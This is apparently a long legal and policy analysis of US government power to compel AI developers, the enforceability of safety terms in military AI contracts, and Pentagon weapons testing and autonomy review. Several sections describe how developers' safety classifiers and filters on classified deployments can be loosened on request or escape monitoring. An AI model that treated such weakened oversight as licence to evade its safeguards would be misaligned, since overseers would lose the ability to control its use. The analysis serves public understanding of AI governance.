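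Free speech would also matter more here. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some of the choices platforms make in arranging other people's posts as protected expression. Anthropic could argue that it makes similar choices when it decides what values Claude should express, and that an order to train in the opposite values would compel speech. The government could reply that a planning tool on a classified network has no public audience, and that nobody would mistake its output for Anthropic's opinions. Several justices in *Moody* questioned how far protection for automated choices should go. Anthropic's claim is stronger when the model refuses on moral grounds than when it refuses because of a badly set filter.

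Compensation would be harder to calculate than for ordinary access, since Anthropic has no list price for removing its safeguards. The government also could not easily compel the people with the necessary skills. The priority power excludes employment contracts, so engineers who objected could resign, and the company might then be unable to fill the order. A court seems more likely to stop this demand than one for the same model on new terms. The strongest grounds are Baker's reading of the statute and the major questions doctrine, because the constitutional claim would require judges to decide how much of an AI model is speech.

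### A training run or release that the developer has paused

The most severe demand concerns work that a developer has stopped. Anthropic delayed its next training run in November 2026, partly to improve alignment. Suppose the Pentagon ordered a developer to resume such a run at once, or to deliver a finished model it was withholding because the model had failed a safety test.

Officials would have a stronger case for compelling delivery of a finished model. The developer is plainly capable of delivering it, so the government could say that only the delivery date was in dispute. In wartime, a judge might also hesitate to let a private company withhold a system that commanders said could save lives. But the exception for items a supplier makes only for its own use closely fits an unreleased model, so a developer that had used the model internally and never sold it could refuse, unless Commerce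 removed that exception too.

Officials would find it even harder to use the act to restart a paused training run, because there is no product yet. They could call training a development service and order the developer to carry it out. The allocation rules let them order a company to act, but the examples in the rules are orders to stop or reduce production, prohibit a use, or divert resources. Officials could more easily use those powers to halt a training run than to restart one, so an administration that feared a dangerous model might find the act useful for ordering a pause.

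Officials sometimes order stopped work to resume. The Congressional Record's *Defense Production Act* index lists House remarks in March 2026 on an Energy Department order to restart oil production at the Sable Offshore pipeline in California. That order is a poor precedent for overriding a company that has stopped because it thinks its own product is unsafe, since Sable had been trying to restart for some time against opposition from state regulators.

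The major questions argument is strongest against orders to train a model, because the power to issue them would let the president set the pace of AI development, and Congress has passed no law that clearly grants that authority. The strength of the speech argument depends on what the government orders. Making a developer publish a model looks more like compelled expression than making it deliver one copy to a classified network, and an order simply to finish training would mostly concern conduct.

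The government could pay the developer for chips, electricity and staff, but that would not compensate people outside the company whom the model might harm. The protection from liability could leave them worse off by blocking their claims against the developer. It also covers penalties, so a developer that broke its published safety framework under a federal order would have a good defence against fines under California's SB 53. In this case, compulsion would override the developer's decision to wait and remove much of the legal pressure to keep its promise.

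### Youngstown and other sources of power

Without a statute, the president probably could not compel a developer to supply or change a model. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which still guides courts, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when he defies its will.

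In 1952 the Defense Production Act included a procedure for requisitioning property, but Truman's lawyers told the Court that it was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. Congress let that part of the act lapse the following year. A president who tried to seize model weights or a data centre today would therefore have less help from the act than Truman had, and a court might read the lapse as a sign that Congress didn't want presidents to have the power.

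*Youngstown* would not automatically defeat an order under Title I, because the president would say that he was acting with Congress's approval. The dispute would again be about what the act authorises. Lee and colleagues point out that Anthropic relied on *Youngstown* in its lawsuit over the president's ban. Anthropic lost its claim that he had exceeded his constitutional powers, so a developer cannot be sure of winning with *Youngstown* even when the president does not invoke the act.

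An older power in the draft law lets the president order materials for the armed forces from a plant that can make them, and take over the plant if the owner refuses. The Defense Production Act lapsed before the Gulf War, so in January 1991 President George H. W. Bush delegated this and similar powers to keep military orders first in line. Congress wrote the law for articles, mines and factories, and a court would have to stretch it to cover a model.

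Emergency economic powers are less useful. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "direct and compel" dealings in property, but only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Large developers have foreign shareholders, and a bold administration might cite their stakes to invoke the act. After the tariff ruling on the same statute, judges would probably resist the use of a sanctions law to control an American developer.

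Other governments have similar powers. The EU's Chips Act lets the European Commission require some chipmakers to put certain orders first in a supply crisis, though it does not cover AI models. China's mobilisation law allows the state to requisition civilian resources, and its 2017 intelligence law requires every organisation to cooperate with state intelligence work. A Chinese developer has no independent court where it could realistically challenge such an order.

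Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the US government and contractors acting with its consent may use a patented invention or copy a copyrighted work without permission, and the owner can generally sue only for compensation. The law doesn't require a developer to hand over weights or trade secrets, or to train a model, so it matters most when the government already has a copy of the model. If the Pentagon went beyond its licence and Anthropic sued for copyright infringement, a court could award money but could not order the Pentagon to stop.

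## Whether safety terms in a contract bind the military in practice

Hegseth did not have to compel any developer, because Anthropic's competitors signed agreements. By 23 February, the day before his ultimatum, xAI had agreed to put its Grok model on classified systems. OpenAI reached its agreement four days later, and Google followed in April. All three accepted "all lawful" use in some form, but OpenAI and Google say they kept the two limits over which Anthropic lost its contract. Whether they did depends on how the limits are written. A contract can prohibit a use outright, repeat what law and policy already require, or let the developer control software that blocks the use.

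### The wording OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract language it reproduces is more qualified. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but may not let it direct autonomous weapons by itself where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

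There may be few such cases. The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no American law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons (Warren 2026). Directive 3000.09 calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which may allow a weapon to find its own targets. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* noted that the commitment made by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was close to this policy and less strict than Anthropic's limit.

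OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen its terms. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence about testing autonomous systems before use cites the directive with its date, 25 January 2023, so the Pentagon has probably committed itself to that version's testing rules. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and Hegseth can change that policy.

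The surveillance terms are stronger, at least since OpenAI amended them on 2 March. The first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing authorities. The amendment prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The ACLU and CDT say current law largely permits this, so the prohibition adds to existing law. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

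The word "deliberate" weakens the amendment, because an analyst who searches a purchased file of phone locations for a foreign agent will process the movements of thousands of Americans without setting out to track any of them. The amendment also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids. A court might well reject that reading, because it would make the mention of purchased data almost redundant.

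OpenAI relies more on technical controls than on the contract's wording. It supplies the model only through the cloud, runs safety software that it can update, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside officials. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy of the model on the weapon or on a computer near it ("edge" deployment), which the contract does not cover. Cloud-only supply would keep OpenAI's model off a drone that has to work without a data link, but it would not stop a model in the cloud from choosing targets and sending them to weapons with a link.

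Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He reportedly wrote it on the day the Pentagon dropped his company for OpenAI. OpenAI criticised other labs for loosening their models' safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies.

### Google, xAI and the suppliers cleared in May

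Google gave up more control than OpenAI. It agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which cites The Information. The reported contract states limits that refer to human oversight and control, but it gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

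More than 600 Google employees signed a letter of protest to the company's chief executive. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, said on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal (Fortune, 2026). He called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He seems right about the technical limits, since a filter hardly restrains a customer who can have it loosened on request. This arrangement is still slightly better than letting the customer control the settings, because an official has to make the request and Google then knows about it.

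There is no public sign that xAI's deal with the Pentagon limits military use of Grok beyond what the law requires. *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (Axios, 2026) reports that xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard Anthropic had refused. A defence official confirmed the deal to Axios.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to run AI on its classified networks, and added Oracle within hours (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026)). The first seven were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. DW reported that the official statement described the purpose as "lawful operational use". According to Fortune, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's.

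Some of these firms matter mostly because they own the clouds that run other companies' models. DW describes Reflection, a start-up, as making open-source AI, although Warren noted that it had not yet released a model publicly. A developer that lets customers download its model's weights keeps no technical control over them, so it would have to put any limits it wanted in the contract.

Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had told Congress nothing about the substance of the eight agreements beyond the words "lawful operational use". She asked Hegseth for the full texts, and asked whether he had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms that he had not offered Anthropic and whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February. The last question matters because the agreement OpenAI described in February and March is the only one of the eight whose limits outsiders can read in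 any detail, and a later agreement could have replaced those limits.

### Whose computers run the model

When a customer uses a developer's public service, each prompt arrives on machines the developer controls. The developer can run classifiers, programs that flag suspicious prompts, and have staff read what they flag. It can also suspend an account or quickly tighten the safeguards.

A developer can see little of how its model is used on a classified network. The weights, prompts and logs stay on machines cut off from the public internet, and the developer's employees need a clearance and the Pentagon's permission to look at them. Anthropic was in this position, and the district court called its limits "purely contractual". Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* concludes that a company has no practical way to check whether the military is using its model lawfully once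 the model is part of classified work.

OpenAI says it has avoided this problem by serving its model from the cloud, but cloud deployment does not by itself give the developer control. Outside cloud companies also helped deploy Claude for the Pentagon, and Anthropic still had no access. Control depends more on who operates the safety software and who may change it. OpenAI says it runs the software, can change it, and can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. On a classified system, though, the Pentagon grants the clearances and approves the connections, so OpenAI keeps that control only as long as the Pentagon cooperates.

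Google told PYMNTS that it offers the government access to its commercial models "including on Google infrastructure", which implies that the models could also run on infrastructure outside Google. Google also sells a version of its cloud that customers can run on their own premises with no connection to Google.

Even a perfect classifier can use only the information it receives. A request to rank twelve vehicles by threat looks the same whether an officer will study the ranking or software will pass it straight to a weapon. A list of phone identifiers doesn't show which phones belong to Americans. OpenAI's cleared engineers could supply some of this context if officials let them see the whole operation, but a few engineers can't monitor a service that may receive millions of prompts.

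The president's June memorandum could further weaken technical controls because it requires a company to get the government's approval before materially modifying a military AI system. If OpenAI updated a classifier to block a new type of military request, officials could plausibly call that a material modification. OpenAI would then need the government's consent to exercise its right to update safety software that is meant to restrain the government.

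Unenforced terms can still affect what people do. Military lawyers and contracting officers read contracts, and a planner who learns that a licence excludes some use will often look for another tool. The best evidence for this is that the Pentagon spent about three months negotiating to remove two limits that Anthropic could neither monitor nor enforce. Officials would have had much less reason to negotiate if they had felt free to ignore the limits.

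### Proving a breach

A supplier that wants to act on a broken term must first learn that officials broke it. How much it would have to establish depends on the wording:

| Term | What the supplier would have to show |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare | The military used Claude in lethal warfare that counts as autonomous, a word the two sides had not settled |
| OpenAI's weapons term | The model independently directed a weapon, and a law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control in that case |
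| OpenAI's amended surveillance term | Officials used the model to track or monitor Americans, and did so deliberately |
| "Any lawful use" with no other limit | Officials broke the law |

The supplier could rarely settle any of these from the prompts alone. It would also need to know where the model's answers went, who approved the action and what the officials intended. Under an "any lawful use" term, it might need the government's legal opinion, which may be secret. An OpenAI engineer with a security clearance who saw a breach could not describe the classified details to company lawyers who had no clearance.

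Secrecy can also defeat a supplier's case in court. In 1991 the Navy cancelled its contract for the A-12 stealth aircraft and blamed General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas for the delays. The companies argued that the government had withheld information about stealth that they needed. The Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) that judges could not examine that defence without exposing state secrets, and so should leave both sides where they had stood before the lawsuit. A developer that accused the Pentagon of misusing its model on a secret mission could expect a similar ruling.

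### What a supplier can do about it

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract". Federal contracts often make this harder than commercial ones. Under the standard disputes clause, a contractor must usually keep performing during a dispute with the government. GSA's usual terms for commercial software likewise require a supplier that suspects a breach to file a claim and keep the service running. The claim goes first to the contracting officer, who works for the agency accused of the breach. The supplier can then appeal to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly award money and seldom order officials to stop an activity.

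Money is a poor remedy when the military breaks a safety term. If the Pentagon pays the agreed price but uses the model for surveillance the contract forbids, the developer has lost no revenue, and a court might award it only a token sum. The harm falls on the people under surveillance, who are not parties to the contract.

Developers with other transaction agreements may find their safety terms easier to enforce, since they can negotiate their own procedure for disputes, including a right to suspend the service. Enforcement is usually harder for a developer that sells through a prime contractor. It has no contract with the government, so it would have to bring its claim against the prime contractor, whose business may be worth far more to it than the case.

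The effect of termination depends on where the model runs. OpenAI could in principle stop a service that it operates. If the Pentagon holds a copy of the weights, the developer can end the licence, but the copy will still work, and the law on government use of copyrighted material would limit the developer's remedy to compensation. Its only other option would be to decline to supply the next model.

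In each case, the supplier would withdraw something that troops rely on, a danger Michael cited as a reason for excluding Anthropic. A company that did so could expect to face the same supply chain powers. It might therefore threaten to terminate the contract over a flagrant and well-documented breach, but it is unlikely to do so over a disputed reading of "deliberate".

### The General Services Administration's clause

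While the Pentagon negotiated with developers one by one, GSA tried to write standard terms for AI sold across the federal government. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and would have overridden most usage policies. It gave the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose", and barred the system from refusing an analysis because of the developer's "discretionary policies". Where GSA's clause conflicted with the developer's own terms, GSA's clause would take precedence.

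GSA added that developers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply. Apparently, they would have had to remove filters that enforced their policies but could have kept any refusals trained into the model. The distinction is arbitrary for the customer, since a refusal is equally inconvenient either way, but it spared developers forced retraining with unpredictable results. An agency and a supplier could also agree on different licence terms for a particular order.

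The draft would also have hindered monitoring. It required "eyes off" handling, under which people could review government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. That protects confidential records, but a developer's safety team often finds misuse by reading conversations before anyone has declared an incident.

After objections from industry, GSA narrowed its proposed clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revision limited the licence to the particular contract's purposes and scope of work and to the model's commercially available features. The new draft also applied only to language models that process government data, and stated that suppliers need not disclose their models' weights.

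GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its regulations that skips formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October and stays in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Under the clause, the government may test a model for bias, safety and any other factors it chooses, and may suspend use at any time. Suppliers must report any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails within seven days, which helps agencies that depend on those guardrails.

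The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The effect depends on how broad the licence is. If an agency orders a model to summarise documents and its licence covers only that work, a ban on autonomous weapons in the terms of service doesn't conflict with the licence and still applies. Under the wider licence in the March wording, the ban would have failed. Neither Will nor Crowell & Moring reports what became of the rule against refusals, but Will reports no return to the wider licence after June. Military offices can order through GSA's schedules, so the clause may apply to some of their routine purchases, but the Pentagon arranges most classified work under its own agreements.

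### The duty to warn in Boyle

Contract terms also affect who pays when military equipment kills someone by mistake. In 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay $725,000. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

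1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers in using the equipment that it knew about and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that designing military equipment means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that officials should make that choice. If juries could hold contractors liable for following it, contractors would refuse the work or raise their prices. He included the third condition because suppliers would otherwise have a reason to withhold warnings, since a warning might lose them the contract and they would not be liable for staying silent.

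The defence matters a great deal to suppliers because American service members generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service, so the manufacturer is the obvious party to sue. Foreign victims face a further obstacle if their claims arise from combat. After the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a federal appeals court rejected claims against both the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis air-defence system on that ground. Courts have since disagreed about how far this rule protects contractors.

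A language model fits the first condition badly, because nobody can write a precise specification for billions of weights the way officials can approve a drawing of a hatch. The Pentagon mostly judges a model by testing what it does. Scalia also excluded stock purchases, writing that the government has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens when an officer orders stock helicopters by model number. A standard commercial language model looks much like a stock helicopter. The developer's defence would be stronger if officials had specified how the model should behave, and stronger still if they had asked for the particular change that caused the harm. *Boyle* may therefore give more protection to a developer that loosens a filter at the government's request, as Google reportedly agreed to do, than to one that insists on its own design.

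The duty to warn has better effects, because it gives a developer a financial reason to tell the Pentagon in writing where its model fails. Amodei did something like this in an email to Michael on 15 January, when he explained that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But the legal defence requires the supplier only to warn of the danger, not to forbid the dangerous use. Once a developer has told officials that its model is unreliable at choosing targets, and they have decided to go ahead, a ban on targeting adds little protection from lawsuits.

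*Boyle* also requires suppliers to warn only about dangers they know of. A developer that never tests its model on battlefield images may have nothing to report, and could be better protected than one that runs the test and describes the result carelessly. A cautious legal department might instead list every conceivable failure, and officials would then struggle to find the few that matter.

Suppliers also have to consider how the Pentagon will react to a warning. In his memorandum, Michael held both Anthropic's contract terms and its publicity against the company. A supplier concerned only with its own liability would do better to send the warning privately and ask for no limit.

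## Whether the military's own safety checks hold when speed is demanded

If suppliers find it safer not to ask for limits, the Pentagon's own testers, lawyers and senior officials have to keep unreliable AI out of weapons. Hegseth has told them to hurry, and his Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. The legal review of new weapons and senior officials' review of autonomous weapons both rest largely on Pentagon policy, so the board could in principle waive either.

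### Security, testing and legal review

Before software runs on a Pentagon network, assessors look for ways an intruder could get in or steal data. A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the system. Neither is mainly judging whether a model gives correct answers, so a secure model can still mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

Testing has a developmental stage, in which engineers look for faults while the builder can still fix them, and an operational stage, in which ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions. Operational testers are independent of the office buying the system, because that office has a schedule to meet.

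Lawyers also review each new weapon to decide whether troops could use it lawfully. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, trace this practice to 1974 and distinguish it from the review in which senior officials decide whether an autonomous weapon meets Pentagon policy. They note that both reviews rely on the same evidence as the testers. Shorter testing therefore weakens both reviews, even if their rules stay the same.

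### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it.

Before development, three officials review the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering (Emil Michael), and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that plans exist for testing the weapon, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended.

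Before the weapon goes into use, the under secretary for acquisition takes Michael's place in the review, and the officials check what has been demonstrated. Testers must have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Operators must be able to understand its displays and switch it off. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. That would be hard to show for a weapon built around a model like Claude, because the developer cannot patch the model, and a replacement may go wrong in different ways.

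The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires officials to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but lets them decide what is acceptable, so an official in a hurry can lower the standard without breaking a rule.

Four groups of weapons do not need senior review, though they still need testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected;
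- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire at objects and an operator supervises them;
- similar weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the widest. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, so the drones search the area for individual vehicles. It is unclear whether the commander "selected" those targets. A weapon's category can also depend on training and orders. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. As of 2023 it was semi-autonomous in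 practice because an operator made the final decision to attack, but a change of orders could make it an autonomous weapon.

Software that only recommends targets may fall outside the directive, which applies only to weapon systems. A language model that ranks targets for an officer would probably need no senior review, even if the officer approved every item within seconds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring such software under review but make the queue much longer.

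Outsiders can't tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 the Pentagon said no weapon had yet needed to go through it, according to Breaking Defense. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked, a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

For an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review's two approvals and the criteria for them. The directive's separate requirements for realistic testing and a legal review still apply, however the Pentagon buys the weapon. A weapon with a waiver should therefore still reach troops with test results and a lawyer's opinion, though the three senior officials may not have read either.

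### Whether the directive changed in 2026

President Trump's June memorandum ordered an update to the directive by 3 September, and Hegseth must review the directive every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Wood and Hamilton, writing on 23 September, still used the 2023 text and treated revision as a proposal.

The memorandum leaves room for either a stricter or a looser directive. The White House told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI rigorously, and it asked for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. In a letter of 12 June, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding or compressed testing. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning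 that a friendly-fire incident could lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one.

### Where the fast routes save time

The Pentagon has several ways to buy faster than its ordinary process allows. The table describes three of them as they stood under instructions issued in 2019 and 2020. Hegseth has been overhauling the acquisition system since November 2025, so details may have changed.

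| Route | Time allowed | Check it shortens or postpones |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent operational need | At most two years, and often months | A quick assessment replaces full operational testing. Within about a year of deployment, officials decide whether to keep the system |
| Rapid prototyping | A working prototype within five years | The programme skips most of the usual process for setting requirements. Troops may keep using prototypes before anyone tests a final version |
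| Software pathway | A first usable release within a year of funding, then at least one a year | Automated tests and users' comments do more of the work. Security officials can approve the process that produces updates instead of each update |

The urgent procurement route accepts faults most openly. A 2002 law requires testers to report any deficiency to the officials deciding on deployment, but it bars the Pentagon's procedure from making a deficiency block deployment automatically. This is sensible if the officials understand the fault, but it works badly when the quick assessment has missed it, because they can't weigh a fault they don't know about.

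The directive's definition of "fielding" includes prototypes in operational use, so a programme using these routes can't avoid senior review by calling its weapon a prototype. But the definition leaves out "testing, exercises, or experiments", and a commander could try a new weapon in a war zone and call it an experiment.

In March 2025, Hegseth made the software pathway the preferred route for software. It suits AI in one respect, because frequent small releases let users find faults early. However, Wood and Hamilton point out that a small change in training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. A test of last month's version therefore reveals less about this month's than it would for ordinary software. They add that testing a retrained model can take longer than building the next one. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies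 so that review runs alongside development. The companies could ignore the advice, which makes the plan easy for them to accept but limits how far it can replace the military's own checks.

Not every new rule has favoured speed. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued in September. It encourages developers to write code with AI but treats that code as "unverified input". A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security, and teams must record which models they used. Pentagon components must also check each AI capability against performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring it in use. These are real safeguards, but AI can produce code much faster than people can review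 it, and a reviewer with a deadline may approve changes too readily.

### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, traces the decision to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the nominee, which gives the office some independence from the services whose weapons it judges.

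*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (Defense One, 2025) reports that Hegseth cut the office from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members in May 2025. Military Times (2025) adds one senior leader to the total. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work, not required by statute, that slowed the delivery of weapons. *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year. That is more than $6 million for each job lost, so most of the saving would have to come from something other than salaries, such as contractors' work. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 request also sought to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

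Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The army, navy and air force run most of the tests themselves, and they don't want their equipment to kill their own troops. This is a fair point about rifles and trucks, because the services have long experience of finding faults in them.

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's test office sets the standards for retesting a weapon after a change, and much of the later testing happens only "as directed by" its director. A service that has just spent a year fielding a system has little reason to ask for more tests. Hegseth's 30-day target for new AI models would make such changes frequent. A small office would have to decide which of them matter, and if it directs fewer tests, the services can run fewer while still following the directive.

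### What auditors found

The checks had weaknesses before 2025. In 2018 GAO reported that testers had found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. One team got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Programme officials had believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

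Auditors found similar carelessness in AI projects. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2020 that military offices and contractors had not consistently used even basic measures, such as strong passwords, to protect their AI data and technology. The Pentagon had at least 685 AI projects by 2021, according to the Government Accountability Office, which found in 2023 that there was still no department-wide guidance on buying AI. Buyers in different services therefore had no common list of questions to ask suppliers about testing.

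GAO's 2025 annual review of weapons shows how a deadline can reduce testing. The Air Force was developing a hypersonic cruise missile through rapid prototyping, which has a five-year limit. Because the design ran late and the deadline did not move, the programme cut its planned flight tests from seven to five. GAO also found that major weapons programmes took almost 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, which is the best evidence for Hegseth's complaint.

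### AI in operations and against drones in 2026

Little reliable evidence exists on how well AI has worked in American operations in 2026. US Central Command has confirmed using AI tools in the war with Iran, and Just Security writes that AI there has automated or advised on steps before and after a weapon fires. Neither account shows how often the tools were wrong or how often an operator noticed.

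Hegseth's orders on drone defence show more clearly how he wants officials to weigh speed. American bases have seen a surge of unauthorised drones, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the task force on the problem, who said in the autumn that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". On 5 November Hegseth ordered officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The corrected order also dropped a sentence about coordinating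 a review before fielding.

The legal review remains, but an official who refuses approval now creates a record that counts against him, while one who approves a faulty weapon creates no such record until something goes wrong. The adviser who passes on the reviews also works for the body responsible for delivering the weapons. Recording delays is still a good idea, because people who argue about slow approvals rarely have figures. If Hegseth also had officials record the known risks of each approval, the Pentagon could compare those risks with the delays.

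### Patriot batteries in 2003

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

A British board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The classification criteria were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had trained to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. The battery had also gone into action before its communications equipment arrived from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

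The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2005. It found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. Exercises before the war had repeatedly shown that the system for telling friend from foe worked poorly, but nobody had fixed it. The board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, enough to make even a very rare error likely. However, Patriot had performed well against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and switching it off would have left troops exposed.

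Testers had already found one of the main faults, so more time for testing would not have helped much here. The Pentagon needed to act on the finding by narrowing the classification criteria, training crews to question what the screen showed, and waiting for the communications equipment. The case also exposes a weakness in Directive 3000.09. The directive exempts a system from senior review if it defends a base against missiles under an operator's supervision, because such a system is meant to fire at objects. The Tornado's crew died because the computer misclassified their aircraft as a missile.

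### Mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq

In February 2005 Marine commanders in western Iraq urgently asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, which have a V-shaped hull that deflects blasts from below. Marine Corps officials instead bought more armoured Humvees, whose flat bottoms take the full force of a blast. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, made the mine-resistant vehicles his top purchasing priority in May 2007, 27 months after the request. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2008 that the Marine Corps officials had stopped processing the request, and that the Pentagon had known about the threat and the vehicles before the war.

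Gates's officials then moved fast, buying several models at once and testing them while factories were building them. They knew the vehicles were top-heavy, too large for many roads and bridges, and vulnerable to some bombs that fire a slug of metal through armour. A Marine Corps review counted 66 accidents between November 2007 and June 2008, nearly 40 of them rollovers. The Pentagon eventually bought about 27,000 of the vehicles for more than $40 billion.

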